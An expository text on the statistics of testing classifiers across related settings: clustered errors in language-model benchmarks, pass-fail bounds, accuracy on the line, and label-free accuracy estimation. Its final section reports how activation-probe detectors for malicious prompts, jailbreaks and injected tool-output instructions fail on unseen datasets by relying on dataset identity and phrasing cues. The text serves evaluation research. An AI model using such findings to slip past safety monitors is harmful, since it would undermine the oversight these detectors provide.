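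Both errors make the confidence interval for the average too narrow, and their effects multiply. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the correlation between settings makes the usual standard error too small by a factor of 2.6, and the underestimate in s makes it too small by a further factor of 1.2. The interval is therefore about a third as wide as it should be for the wider population.

The second error is much smaller when there are several families, because the differences between them then appear in the data. In the example with four families of five settings each, s is only about 7% too low, and the prediction interval for a setting from a new family is about 11% too narrow.

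### Pass-fail tests on related settings

The rule that 59 passes limit the failing share to 5% also requires the settings to be independent. Suppose the 59 settings come from ten families, and all the settings in a family pass or fail together. The tester has in effect run ten tests. If 5% of families fail, the chance that ten random families all pass is 0.95^10, or 60%. Ten passes show only that at most 26% of families fail, at 95% confidence.

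Extra settings from the same family help if only some of that family's settings fail. Suppose a tenth of families are bad, and half the settings in a bad family fail, so that 5% of all settings fail. A test on one setting from each of ten families has a 60% chance of finding no failures. With 59 settings spread over the ten families, that chance falls to 36%, compared with 5% for 59 independent settings. Testing more settings from the same families can't bring it below 35%, the chance that all ten families are good.

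Safety engineers meet this problem when software passes every test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which the test after a failure also fails with probability λ. If a share x of tests fail overall, the chance of n passes in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

For x = 5% and n = 59, the chance of passing every test is 5% if the tests are independent (λ = x), 20% if λ is 0.5, and 70% if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, the chance is 95% for any number of tests, so further passes add no confidence.

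Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks there is a small chance, such as 5%, that the tests are positively correlated, and they work out the worst case consistent with that doubt. As passes accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below the target rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Independent tests of a system that can fail must eventually produce a failure, so a very long run of passes becomes better evidence that the tests are correlated than that the system is good. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that the system can fail.

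### Clustered errors in language-model benchmarks

Language model researchers have measured the effect of clustering most often among the questions within one benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones. A clustered standard error adds, for every pair of questions in the same group, the product of their deviations from the average score. These products roughly cancel if the scores within groups are unrelated. If the scores within groups are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation.

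DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each maths problem in ten languages. The last column of the table shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
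| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number of independent questions is about a third of RACE-H's, so a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its precision.

The subjects within a benchmark also affect how uncertain its score is. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, ran six small language models on it, one of which scored 45% in its worst subject and 94% in its best. Treating every question as independent gives 95% margins of 0.7 to 0.8 points for the average over subjects. Their method, which treats the subjects as draws from a larger pool, gives 3.3 to 5.3 points. Part of that increase comes from a cautious inequality, but the ordinary formula applied to the 57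 subject scores still gives about 2.5 to 4.4 points.

The right margin of error depends on the population the score is meant to describe. Someone who only wants the score on MMLU can ignore how its subjects were chosen, because that choice adds no uncertainty to that score. By Lin and colleagues' bound, a random sample of 5,000 MMLU questions estimates the full score to within 1.54 points with 95% confidence.

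Whole benchmarks also overlap. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard that scores 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. In a separate benchmark for calling software functions, 20 categories formed only seven groups, and the Python, Java and JavaScript versions of simple calls seemed to test the same skill.

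Sha and Zhao summarise the six leaderboard scores by an "effective dimensionality" of 1.7. If k scores have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, this measure equals k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ²), which is the formula for the effective number with ρ² in place of ρ. For six such scores, a value of 1.7 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.71, which gives an effective number of only 1.3. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that 12 of 54 benchmarks contribute independent signal, meaning that no two of the 12 have a correlation of 0.7 or more. This is a loose standard for independence, since 12 scores with pairwise correlations of 0.69 would meet it but have an effective number of 1.4.

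These are correlations across models, and they are high partly because strong models do well on nearly everything. A second benchmark may therefore add little when choosing between models, but these correlations don't measure the ρ in the formulas for testing one finished classifier, which is how far that classifier's scores share a cause. The correlations also depend on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation between a maths benchmark and a reasoning benchmark of about 0.5 across all the models and −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known ones.

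### Similar inputs do not imply similar errors

Estimating ρ from how alike the datasets look would be convenient because it wouldn't require running a classifier. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, measured how unfamiliar the images in each setting of several standard benchmarks were relative to the other settings. The settings within a benchmark clustered together. If a classifier is trained on three settings from such a benchmark, the fourth may therefore be an easier test than an unrelated dataset.

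However, the same paper shows that distance between images can predict performance poorly. Son and colleagues trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Performance had a correlation of only −0.10 with how unfamiliar the images were, compared with −0.76 for a measure that also included how unfamiliar the class names were.

Studies of language models have found similar results. For programming tasks, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of just 0.06 between how many software libraries two tasks shared and how similarly models passed or failed them. All the task features they could observe explained 10.6% of the variation in those pass-fail correlations. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) compared written descriptions of tasks with the residuals, the part of the scores that general ability didn't explain. Tasks with similar descriptions did not clearly tend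 to have correlated residuals (0.014, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.061).

Similar test settings count for less because a classifier's errors are correlated across settings that share something it relies on. For example, two hospitals with different scanners may produce X-rays that look quite different, but both may take them after inserting a chest tube. A tester who groups settings by appearance would count the hospitals as two families, which is correct if the classifier relies on the scanner but wrong if it relies on the tube. Records of who collected and labelled the data, and how, are a better basis for grouping, although they can also miss a shared cause.

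### Testing by family

If developers leave out one setting at a time, the training data can still contain settings closely related to the test setting. Leaving out a whole family of related settings avoids this. Lin and Lin did so when they predicted how models would rank on 120 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks into 60 families by shared question sources or derivations, and withheld each family as a block.

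Withholding one family of datasets at a time can't remove a cause that all the families share. The company with twenty spam datasets could withhold one topic at a time, but the same language model would have written both the training messages and the held-out ones. De Jong and colleagues point out that if patients are interchangeable across groups, leaving out a group is equivalent to ordinary cross-validation. The result then measures whether the model's performance is reproducible, not whether it transfers to different populations.

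A tester can estimate the uncertainty of an average by drawing families at random with replacement, averaging all the settings in them, and repeating this many times. This preserves the correlation within families without requiring an estimate of ρ, but it works badly when there are few families. With four, the standard deviation of the resampled averages is about 13% too small. If the tester also multiplies it by the usual 1.96 instead of the 3.18 that four families require, the interval is only about half as wide as it should be.

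Clustered standard errors have the same weakness. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the customary minimum and says that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated benchmarks of up to 100 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors did not have their stated coverage.

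Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models for such cases, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a multilevel version for evaluation data that are nested in tasks and broader domains. A multilevel model for families treats each setting's true score as

overall mean + family effect + setting effect.

The two effects have separate variances, and ρ is the family variance divided by the sum of both. The model can therefore give different forecasts for different deployments. In the example with four families of five settings each, ρ = 0.6 and τ = 6 points, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 6.5 points for a setting from a new family. The standard deviation is 4.2 points for a new setting from a tested family when the forecast is based on that family's average.

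Those figures assume that the tester knows ρ, but four families are too few to estimate it precisely. If the true ρ is 0.6 and the scores follow a normal curve, the standard estimate from four families of five falls between zero and 0.87 in 95% of samples, even with unlimited cases in each setting. The estimated effective number of settings then ranges from 20 down to 4.5. A Bayesian model can narrow this range only through its prior assumptions.

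A tester can't estimate ρ from a single family. Twenty scores with a correlation of 0.3 look exactly like twenty independent scores with a smaller spread, because the tester has only one draw of the shared cause.

A tester with few families can avoid estimating ρ by setting it to 1, which counts each family as one setting. In the example this gives 4 settings instead of 5.9, a modest loss compared with the risk of assuming 20. For the twenty spam datasets it gives 1, which is too few to calculate a prediction interval.

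## What happens when test settings do not represent deployment

Suppose a company tests its spam filter on datasets from 59 unrelated American sources, which count as 59 independent settings. If the filter passes all 59 tests, the company can put an upper limit of 5% on the share of settings where the filter fails, but only among American sources. If the filter fails on most spam from elsewhere, testing it on another thousand American datasets won't reveal that, and will make the company more confident in an estimate that doesn't apply to that spam.

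This kind of bias often comes from choosing test settings for convenience. A hospital needs research staff and digital records before it can share labelled data, but hospitals with neither may still use the classifier. The tester can work out how much harm a given amount of bias could do.

### Two bounds on the failing share

Let η (eta) be the share of deployment settings that the tester had no chance of drawing. The tests say nothing about these, so the cautious assumption is that the classifier fails in all of them. If it fails in at most a share γ of the others, its failing share over the whole deployment population is at most

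(1 − η)γ + η.

For γ = 5% and η = 10%, the bound is 14.5%. More tests can push γ towards zero, but the bound never falls below η. A tester who wants an overall bound of 5% needs 97 passes when η is 2%, compared with 59 when η is zero, and no number of passes is enough when η is 5% or more.

The same reasoning applies to an average. If the classifier's mean accuracy is 88% in the settings the tester could reach, and η is 10%, its mean over all settings could be anywhere from 79.2% to 89.2%.

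A different bound applies when the tester could have drawn every kind of setting found in deployment, but in the wrong proportions. If no kind is more than W times as common in deployment as in testing, then failing settings are also at most W times as common. So if their share of the tested population is at most γ, their share in deployment is at most Wγ. With W = 4, a 5% limit for deployment requires a 1.25% limit for the tested population, which takes 239 passes.

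| Largest ratio W | Passes needed for a 5% limit in deployment | Limit that 59 passes give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 5% |
| 2 | 119 | 10% |
| 4 | 239 | 20% |
| 10 | 598 | 50% |

In the population where a tenth of settings reverse a cue, a representative sample of 59 settings will include no reversing settings 0.2% of the time. If reversing settings make up only 2.5% of those a tester draws from, this rises to 22%.

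The bound assumes that the classifier fails exactly in the settings tested least. This is pessimistic but plausible, because developers fix the failures they see, and they see most failures in the settings they test often. W is also easy to underestimate. Rural hospitals may be twice as common in deployment as in testing, while rural hospitals with old scanners are twenty times as common. A tester who records only location will find just the ratio of 2.

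Testers who know the proportions of each type of setting in deployment can correct an average by reweighting. Suppose 40 of 50 tested hospitals are urban, but 70% of the hospitals that will use the classifier are rural. If accuracy averages 90% in the urban hospitals and 80% in the rural ones, the plain average is 88% and the reweighted one is 83%. The reweighted average is less precise because it depends heavily on ten rural hospitals. If scores vary equally within both groups, it is about as precise as an average from 20 hospitals in the right proportions.

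Instead of a ratio, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance between distributions. Their bound covers every distribution of cases within a chosen distance of the tested one. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. A 90:10 mix of two types of case is about 0.10 from an 80:20 mix. By their formula, a classifier with a 10% error rate on the tested distribution can have an error rate of at most about 20% within that distance. In this example, the error rate reaches 20% if all the errors are on the rarer type, because that type's share of cases has doubled.

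A setting where a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time is at a distance of 0.63 from one where the cue agrees 10% of the time. At that distance, the limit on the same classifier's error rate is 90%. The method works for any classifier, including very large networks, but someone has to specify how far deployment is from the test data.

### Testing one model for many known settings

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study a tester who has one finished model and knows all m settings in advance. The tester wants to estimate the model's average error in each setting so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimates are accurate to within ε.

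If the settings have no cases in common, testing a model in one may give no information about its error in another. In the proof, each setting consists of a single question, which the model answers wrongly slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Determining which is true takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts per question, so m settings require on the order of m/ε² test cases. Estimating only the worst setting's error requires a total of the same order, because any of the m settings could be the worst.

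If the settings overlap, the tester can reuse cases through importance weighting:

1. Choose one distribution q that covers all the settings, and draw test cases from it.
2. For setting i, multiply the error on each case z by p_i(z)/q(z), where p_i(z) is how common the case is in that setting.
3. Average the weighted errors to estimate the error in setting i.

Cases that are rare in q but common in setting i get large weights, which make the average noisy. The chi-squared divergence measures this:

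χ²(p‖q) = the average, over cases drawn from q, of (p/q − 1)².

For a given q, one of the m settings has the largest divergence. The chi-squared radius V is the smallest value that this largest divergence can take, over all choices of q. It is 0 if all the settings are identical and m − 1 if no two overlap. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed is at most on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

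(The method splits the cases into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, so that a few very large weights can't ruin the estimate.) The same arithmetic applies to the 50 hospitals above, where 1 + χ² is about 2.56 and 50/2.56 is about 20.

Sharing test cases across settings can greatly reduce the number needed. For example, if 1,000 settings each draw evenly from a different half of the same list of case types, and q covers the whole list evenly, then every weight is 0 or 2 and V is at most 1. By a standard inequality, about 8,500 shared cases are then enough for a margin of 5 points in every setting with a δ of 5%, compared with about 2.1 million if each setting is tested separately.

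These formulas give the number of cases needed, but not how many hospitals to test in before trusting a classifier at an untested one. They also assume that the tester knows how often each case and its right answer occur together in every setting. Wu and colleagues leave partly known families of settings to future work.

A tester who knew how the settings in the family differ might need only one. In the toy model, settings differ only in how often the cue agrees with the label, and the cue-following classifier is right in 92% of cases where the two agree and in 32% of the others. A tester who measures those two rates in one setting can calculate the accuracy in any other from how often the cue agrees with the label there, as with the daylight and dusk photos in the first section. In practice, the tester rarely knows what the cue is, let alone that nothing else varies.

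Wu and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for rule-like capabilities, such as always adding correctly, where one wrong sum refutes the claim. They consider yes-or-no functions of n bits that a fairly small circuit can compute, and let "yes" mark a failure. A tester who makes T queries cannot reliably estimate the number of failures to within M if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2).

In the proof, all the failures lie in one run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. At least three quarters of the time, the queries miss that run and find no failures. Adding two 20-bit numbers takes a 40-bit input, so there are about a trillion possible inputs. By this formula, a million queries can't reliably distinguish a model with no failures from one with about 275,000.

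That is still only one failure in four million inputs. The theorem rules out a claim about every input, but random sampling can still support a claim about most inputs. Knowing something about the model's structure can also help. If we know that the model computes the parity of some subset of the bits (whether the number of ones in the subset is odd), then a model that uses the wrong subset will be wrong on exactly half of all inputs, and ten random tests will reveal the error 99.9% of the time.

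### Accuracy on the line

Most researchers can't list the settings where a classifier will be used, so they test on available datasets. Which datasets they choose can reverse a conclusion, and this choice has shaped the debate about whether spurious cues matter much.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on a new dataset, after converting both to positions on the normal curve. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on one collection of small photos and tested on a later imitation of it. It was 0.984 for models tested on satellite images from later years and scored on the region where they were least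 accurate.

The line relating models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data usually lay below equality, so models were less accurate on the new data. But the model that did better on familiar data nearly always did better on the new data too. Changing model size, training time or the amount of training data moved a model along the same line. If this held everywhere, developers could choose between classifiers without testing them in any new setting. They would still need labelled data from the new setting to estimate the chosen classifier's score there, because each new dataset has its own line.

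One explanation is a model in which many features follow normal curves and the shift moves the average case in a random direction. With so many features, that direction almost never lines up with the features a given linear classifier relies on. As a result, when accuracies are converted to positions on the normal curve, every classifier's position shrinks by nearly the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, an accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, and 90% becomes 81.5%.

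The argument fails if the direction of the shift depends on what the classifiers have learned. Miller and colleagues note that this can happen when an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the shift. A reversed cue has a similar effect without an adversary, because the classifiers learned to use that cue in training.

The line also failed on their only medical dataset. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Familiar accuracy predicted new accuracy very well for photos and satellite images but not for the slides, so someone who had looked at only one of these groups would have drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who had looked at only the other.

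### When a benchmark can expose a cue

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many benchmarks show accuracy on the line because their new data don't lower the scores of models that rely on cues. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it lacks such a shift. Stanford HAI explains that on a misspecified benchmark, a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on the new data.

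The linear Gaussian model from earlier sections can illustrate how far a cue has to weaken before using it lowers accuracy. Suppose that in training, a stable feature and a cue each have a mean of 1 for positive cases, a mean of −1 for negative cases, and a variance of 1. They are equally informative, so the best classifier on the training data weights them equally. The table compares this classifier with one that uses only the stable feature.

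| Mean of the cue in the new setting | Uses both features | Uses the stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 84% |

The two classifiers tie when the mean is about 0.41, so the classifier that relies on the cue still scores higher in a test setting where the cue has lost half its strength. This is the same ranking as on the training data, even though the drop in accuracy from 92% to 86% makes the setting look like a serious test.

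Salaudeen and colleagues audited two popular benchmark suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most of the datasets show accuracy on the line. They also found spurious cues in Civil Comments, a dataset of two million comments from news sites. They recommend testing robustness to such cues on datasets without accuracy on the line, and not averaging results across datasets with and without it. To build more datasets without it, they suggest looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that change correlations in the data.

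*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguished diversity shift, which brings in unfamiliar kinds of input, from correlation shift, which changes the link between a cue and the label. Most earlier research had used datasets dominated by diversity shift.

Whether a benchmark is defective, however, depends on its purpose. If its settings were a random sample of deployment, and accuracy on the line held in all of them, the cues would be mostly harmless there, and developers would be right to keep using them. The benchmark would be "misspecified" only in the sense that it couldn't measure robustness to cues. In the audit, the usual datasets contained few harmful reversals. But nobody drew those datasets at random from any deployment population, so we can't infer from the audit how many reversals a hospital or a phone app will encounter.

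Using the subset search described in the first section, Salaudeen and colleagues found that reversals can also occur within a dataset whose average looks fine. The cases in those subsets might simply be difficult. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the most misclassified examples to avoid confusing difficulty with reliance on a cue.

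### What unlabelled cases can add

A hospital considering a classifier usually has thousands of its own unlabelled X-rays. These show how its patients differ from those in the tests, which helps to estimate the ratio W. Several methods also estimate the classifier's accuracy from its outputs on the unlabelled X-rays.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it ranked the models by predicted and by true accuracy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, and a negative correlation means it tended to rank worse models higher.

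Four methods did best overall:

- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds a cut-off for the classifier's confidence and predicts that its accuracy equals the share of new cases above it.
- Neighbourhood invariance (NI) checks how often the answer stays the same when the image changes slightly.
- Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer.
- COTT compares the classifier's answers on the new cases with the true labels in the old data, and discounts small differences.

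| New data | ATC | NI | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Animals at new camera traps | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
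| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The methods work well on artificial damage, such as added fog, which is what most earlier papers tested them on. They are much less reliable on the camera traps and the slides, and mostly useless or worse where a cue misleads the classifier. The agreement method's failure on the slides makes sense, because *Agreement-on-the-Line* introduced the underlying pattern for cases where accuracy on the line holds.

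Yu and colleagues attribute the failures in the last three rows to overconfidence. In CelebA's training photos, blond people are mostly women, so a classifier confidently labels blond men as not blond. It is as confident about these photos as about familiar ones, so a method that estimates accuracy from confidence predicts equally high accuracy for both.

Every case in a worst group has the same right answer, which could also explain COTT's results. A perfect classifier would give that one answer throughout, and because this differs from the mix of labels in the old data, COTT would predict a low accuracy for it. To check that the cue matters, Yu and colleagues applied five methods that don't need varied labels to single classes of a dataset without a strong cue. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. The same five methods average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50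 on the chest X-rays. The cue therefore seems to cause much of the drop in correlation, although the comparison includes only one dataset without a strong cue.

Better methods can't fully solve the problem, because two settings can have identical unlabelled data but opposite right answers. In the toy model, the stable feature and the cue agree in 74% of cases when the cue is right 90% of the time, and in 26% when the cue is right only 10% of the time. A hospital would notice that change without any labels. But it would see exactly the same unlabelled data if the cue were still right 90% of the time and the "stable" feature had become right only 20% of the time. The cue-following classifier's accuracy is 38% if the cue has changed and 62% if the "stable" feature has.

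Unlabelled cases can indicate that something has changed, but estimating the classifier's score from them requires assuming which relation between inputs and labels stayed the same. Labelling some cases is often easier, and twenty are almost always enough to tell an accuracy of 38% from one of 86%.

### Choosing hard settings on purpose

Testers can also look for settings in which they expect the classifier to fail. If a tenth of all settings reverse a cue, five settings chosen at random will include at least one reversed setting 41% of the time. If the tester can guess well enough that each chosen setting has a 50% chance of being reversed, that rises to 97%. The next section describes tests that researchers have built for lie detectors in which a cue is deliberately reversed.

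Scores from such tests don't estimate average accuracy over the population. The tester who picked five settings, about half of them reversed, would see a mean accuracy of around 63%, while the true mean is 82.6%. ImageNet-A, one of the datasets in *ODP-Bench*, is an extreme case. It consists of photos that a leading model of the time had misclassified, so that model's score on them is almost useless for estimating how often it is wrong on ordinary photos.

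Passes are also hard to interpret when the tester chooses the settings, because the 59-pass rule requires random draws. If the tester guesses wrong about what makes a setting hard, the chosen settings may be easier than average. Theorems about training have a similar limit. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies training when an adversary chooses the settings, and derives a classifier that is competitive with the worst member of a benchmark class on every target setting. But its guarantee that this worst member will also do well in a new setting applies to settings drawn at random from one population.

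A tester can combine the two aims by sorting settings into groups and drawing at random within each. Suppose the tester knows which settings are likely to reverse the cue and that they make up a tenth of the population. Five random draws from that group and five from the rest give accuracies of about 38% and 87.5%. Weighting these by 0.1 and 0.9 gives the correct mean of 82.6%, with a standard error of about 0.35 points if each setting has plenty of cases. Ten draws from the whole population would give a standard error of 4.7 points and miss the reversed settings 35% of the time.

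The gain is this large only because the groups in the example match the failures perfectly. The tester also has to know how common each group is in deployment. Otherwise, the ten tests show that the classifier fails badly in some settings, but not how often a user will encounter those settings.

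## How detectors for language models score on data sources they have not seen

Companies that run language models use detectors to flag dangerous inputs and dishonest outputs. Many of these detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to study what information activations contain and have since adapted them into safety monitors.

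Developers usually train and test probes on public datasets, so each dataset is a setting. Researchers have tested probes on wide collections of datasets, and on a few small ones built to make a suspected cue misleading.

### Malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The benign prompts include ordinary questions and office emails. Fomin merged one small dataset into a related one, leaving 17 for testing.

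Fomin first tested probes by ordinary cross-validation, splitting the pooled prompts into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. Every dataset therefore supplied both training and test cases. Fomin then repeated the tests with whole datasets held out of training.

| Language model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
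| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four probes score nearly perfectly in cross-validation, even though two of them transfer much worse than the others. On the six datasets with an official test set, the Llama probe's accuracy on that set was 1 to 25 points higher than when Fomin held out the whole dataset from training.

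A dataset that is easy for one probe can be very hard for another, so developers can't assume their detector will do well on a dataset because somebody else's did. On one dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, held-out accuracy was 98.9% for the Llama probe and 0% for the smallest Qwen probe.

Each held-out dataset has its own probe, and the pooled AUROC is calculated by ranking the outputs of all 17 probes in a single list. If one probe's outputs are generally higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even if both rank their own prompts well. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so part of the gap may come from shifted outputs rather than bad ranking.

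### How a dataset gives away the label

Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe can label prompts from these eleven by recognising which dataset they came from. In cross-validation this cue also works on the test cases, because they come from the same datasets as the training cases. The pneumonia study had the same kind of cue, where recognising the hospital helped to predict the disease.

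A classifier can easily tell which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained one on the Llama model's activations, and it named the correct dataset for 89% of prompts, compared with about 6% by guessing. With sparse-autoencoder features, which re-express the activations as many values that are mostly zero, it was correct for 97%.

That shows the cue is available to the probes, but not that it causes the gap. Fomin examined the 50 features with the most weight in one probe and classed 14 as shortcuts because leaving out one of the training datasets cut their weight by more than half or changed its sign. Removing all 14 changed the score by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

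In another experiment, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions hardly changed it. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply remove the first kind. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

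The gap also remains in datasets that contain both classes, where identifying the dataset isn't enough to determine the label. It averages 12.5 points across five of these six datasets (the sixth is 95% malicious). A probe may exploit some regularity within each dataset, or the held-out dataset may contain attacks unlike any in the training data, but we can't tell which from these results.

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and could benefit from doubts about existing detectors. But the main finding is that Fomin's own probes are weak, and university researchers had already reported a larger drop. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models, each time using one benign and one malicious dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on new cases from the same two datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on two other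 malicious datasets.

Those probes had only two datasets, one for each class, so they could separate the classes perfectly by recognizing the dataset. They were 79% to 95% accurate on an unfamiliar benign dataset, but they seem to have labeled most unfamiliar prompts benign, which would make them miss most prompts in an unfamiliar malicious dataset. A classifier that only counted words also scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar datasets, so high scores there are weak evidence that a probe has learned what makes a prompt harmful.

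Wang and colleagues then tested whether the probes were reacting to how a request is phrased. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. When the researchers also rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes were therefore using phrasing as a cue, at least when their training did little to discourage it.

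More recent methods still have trouble with new datasets. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trains detectors on one dataset and tests them on another, in 12 combinations. In one comparison, a standard classifier raised false alarms on 47% of benign prompts and missed 17% of malicious ones. The paper's own method lowered false alarms to 33% but missed 26% of malicious prompts. Twelve combinations are less varied than 12 separate datasets would be, because four datasets are enough to produce them.

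### What the published scores predict for another dataset

Fomin lists the Llama probe's accuracy on all 17 held-out datasets, so we can apply the earlier calculations to them. The scores range from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. Little of this spread is due to chance, because even the smallest dataset has 400 prompts.

The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 72% to 89%. The prediction interval for an eighteenth dataset is 45% to over 100%, or 19% to 99.6% when computed on the logit scale. Either way, the probe could be nearly perfect on the next dataset or wrong about half the time. With a pass mark of 70%, the probe fails on four of the 17 datasets, so at 95% confidence it could fail on up to 46% of all such datasets.

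These intervals treat the 17 datasets as independent draws. Fomin sorts them into six groups by type of attack, with one group for benign sources. The table repeats the calculation with one average per group, and then for each kind of dataset separately. Upper limits above 100% appear as 100%.

| Scores used | Number of scores | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
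| All datasets | 17 | 80.6% | 16.4 | 45% to 100% |
| Group averages | 6 | 77.5% | 9.9 | 50% to 100% |
| Malicious prompts only | 6 | 73.2% | 21.2 | 14% to 100% |
| Benign prompts only | 5 | 93.5% | 6.7 | 73% to 100% |
| Both classes | 6 | 77.2% | 11.4 | 46% to 100% |

The second row forecasts the average score over a whole new group of datasets, which makes grouping appear to give a slightly more precise forecast. A company faces one stream of prompts, which is more like a single dataset. Scores within a group have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and including this variation in the forecast gives a lower limit of about 34% for one dataset from a new group.

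The grouping explains little of the variation in accuracy. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plainly harmful requests, but accuracy is 91% on the first and 43% on the second. The estimated correlation within groups is only about 0.1, which would make the 17 datasets equivalent to about 14 independent ones. With six groups, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7. The estimate also wouldn't reflect a cause shared by all 17 datasets. One possible cause is that they are all public collections, which may differ from customers' private conversations with a company's model.

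Holding out a whole group of related datasets is a more direct check. When Fomin trained a probe on neither AdvBench nor HarmBench, its accuracy on the two together fell from 71% to 45%. Much of the earlier score on each therefore probably came from training on the other. Over all groups, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, and on one dataset of malicious emails it rose by 10 points when related datasets were left out of training.

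### What single-class datasets and refitted probes do to the calculation

Accuracy is the share of attacks the probe catches on a dataset with only malicious prompts, and the share of harmless prompts it lets through on a dataset with only benign ones. The mean of 80.6% combines these two quantities. A probe that flagged everything would score 100% on six datasets and 0% on five, so the spread in the first row depends partly on where the developer sets the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would raise the scores on the malicious datasets and reduce those on the benign ones, without changing how the probe ranks the prompts.

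A company would want separate forecasts for missed attacks and false alarms. On average, the probe catches 73% of attacks and lets through 94% of harmless prompts, but on a new source those rates could fall as low as 14% and 73%. If one prompt in a thousand is malicious, nearly all alarms are false even at the average rates. The six datasets that contain both harmless and malicious prompts seem a better basis for a forecast, although two of them are over 90% malicious.

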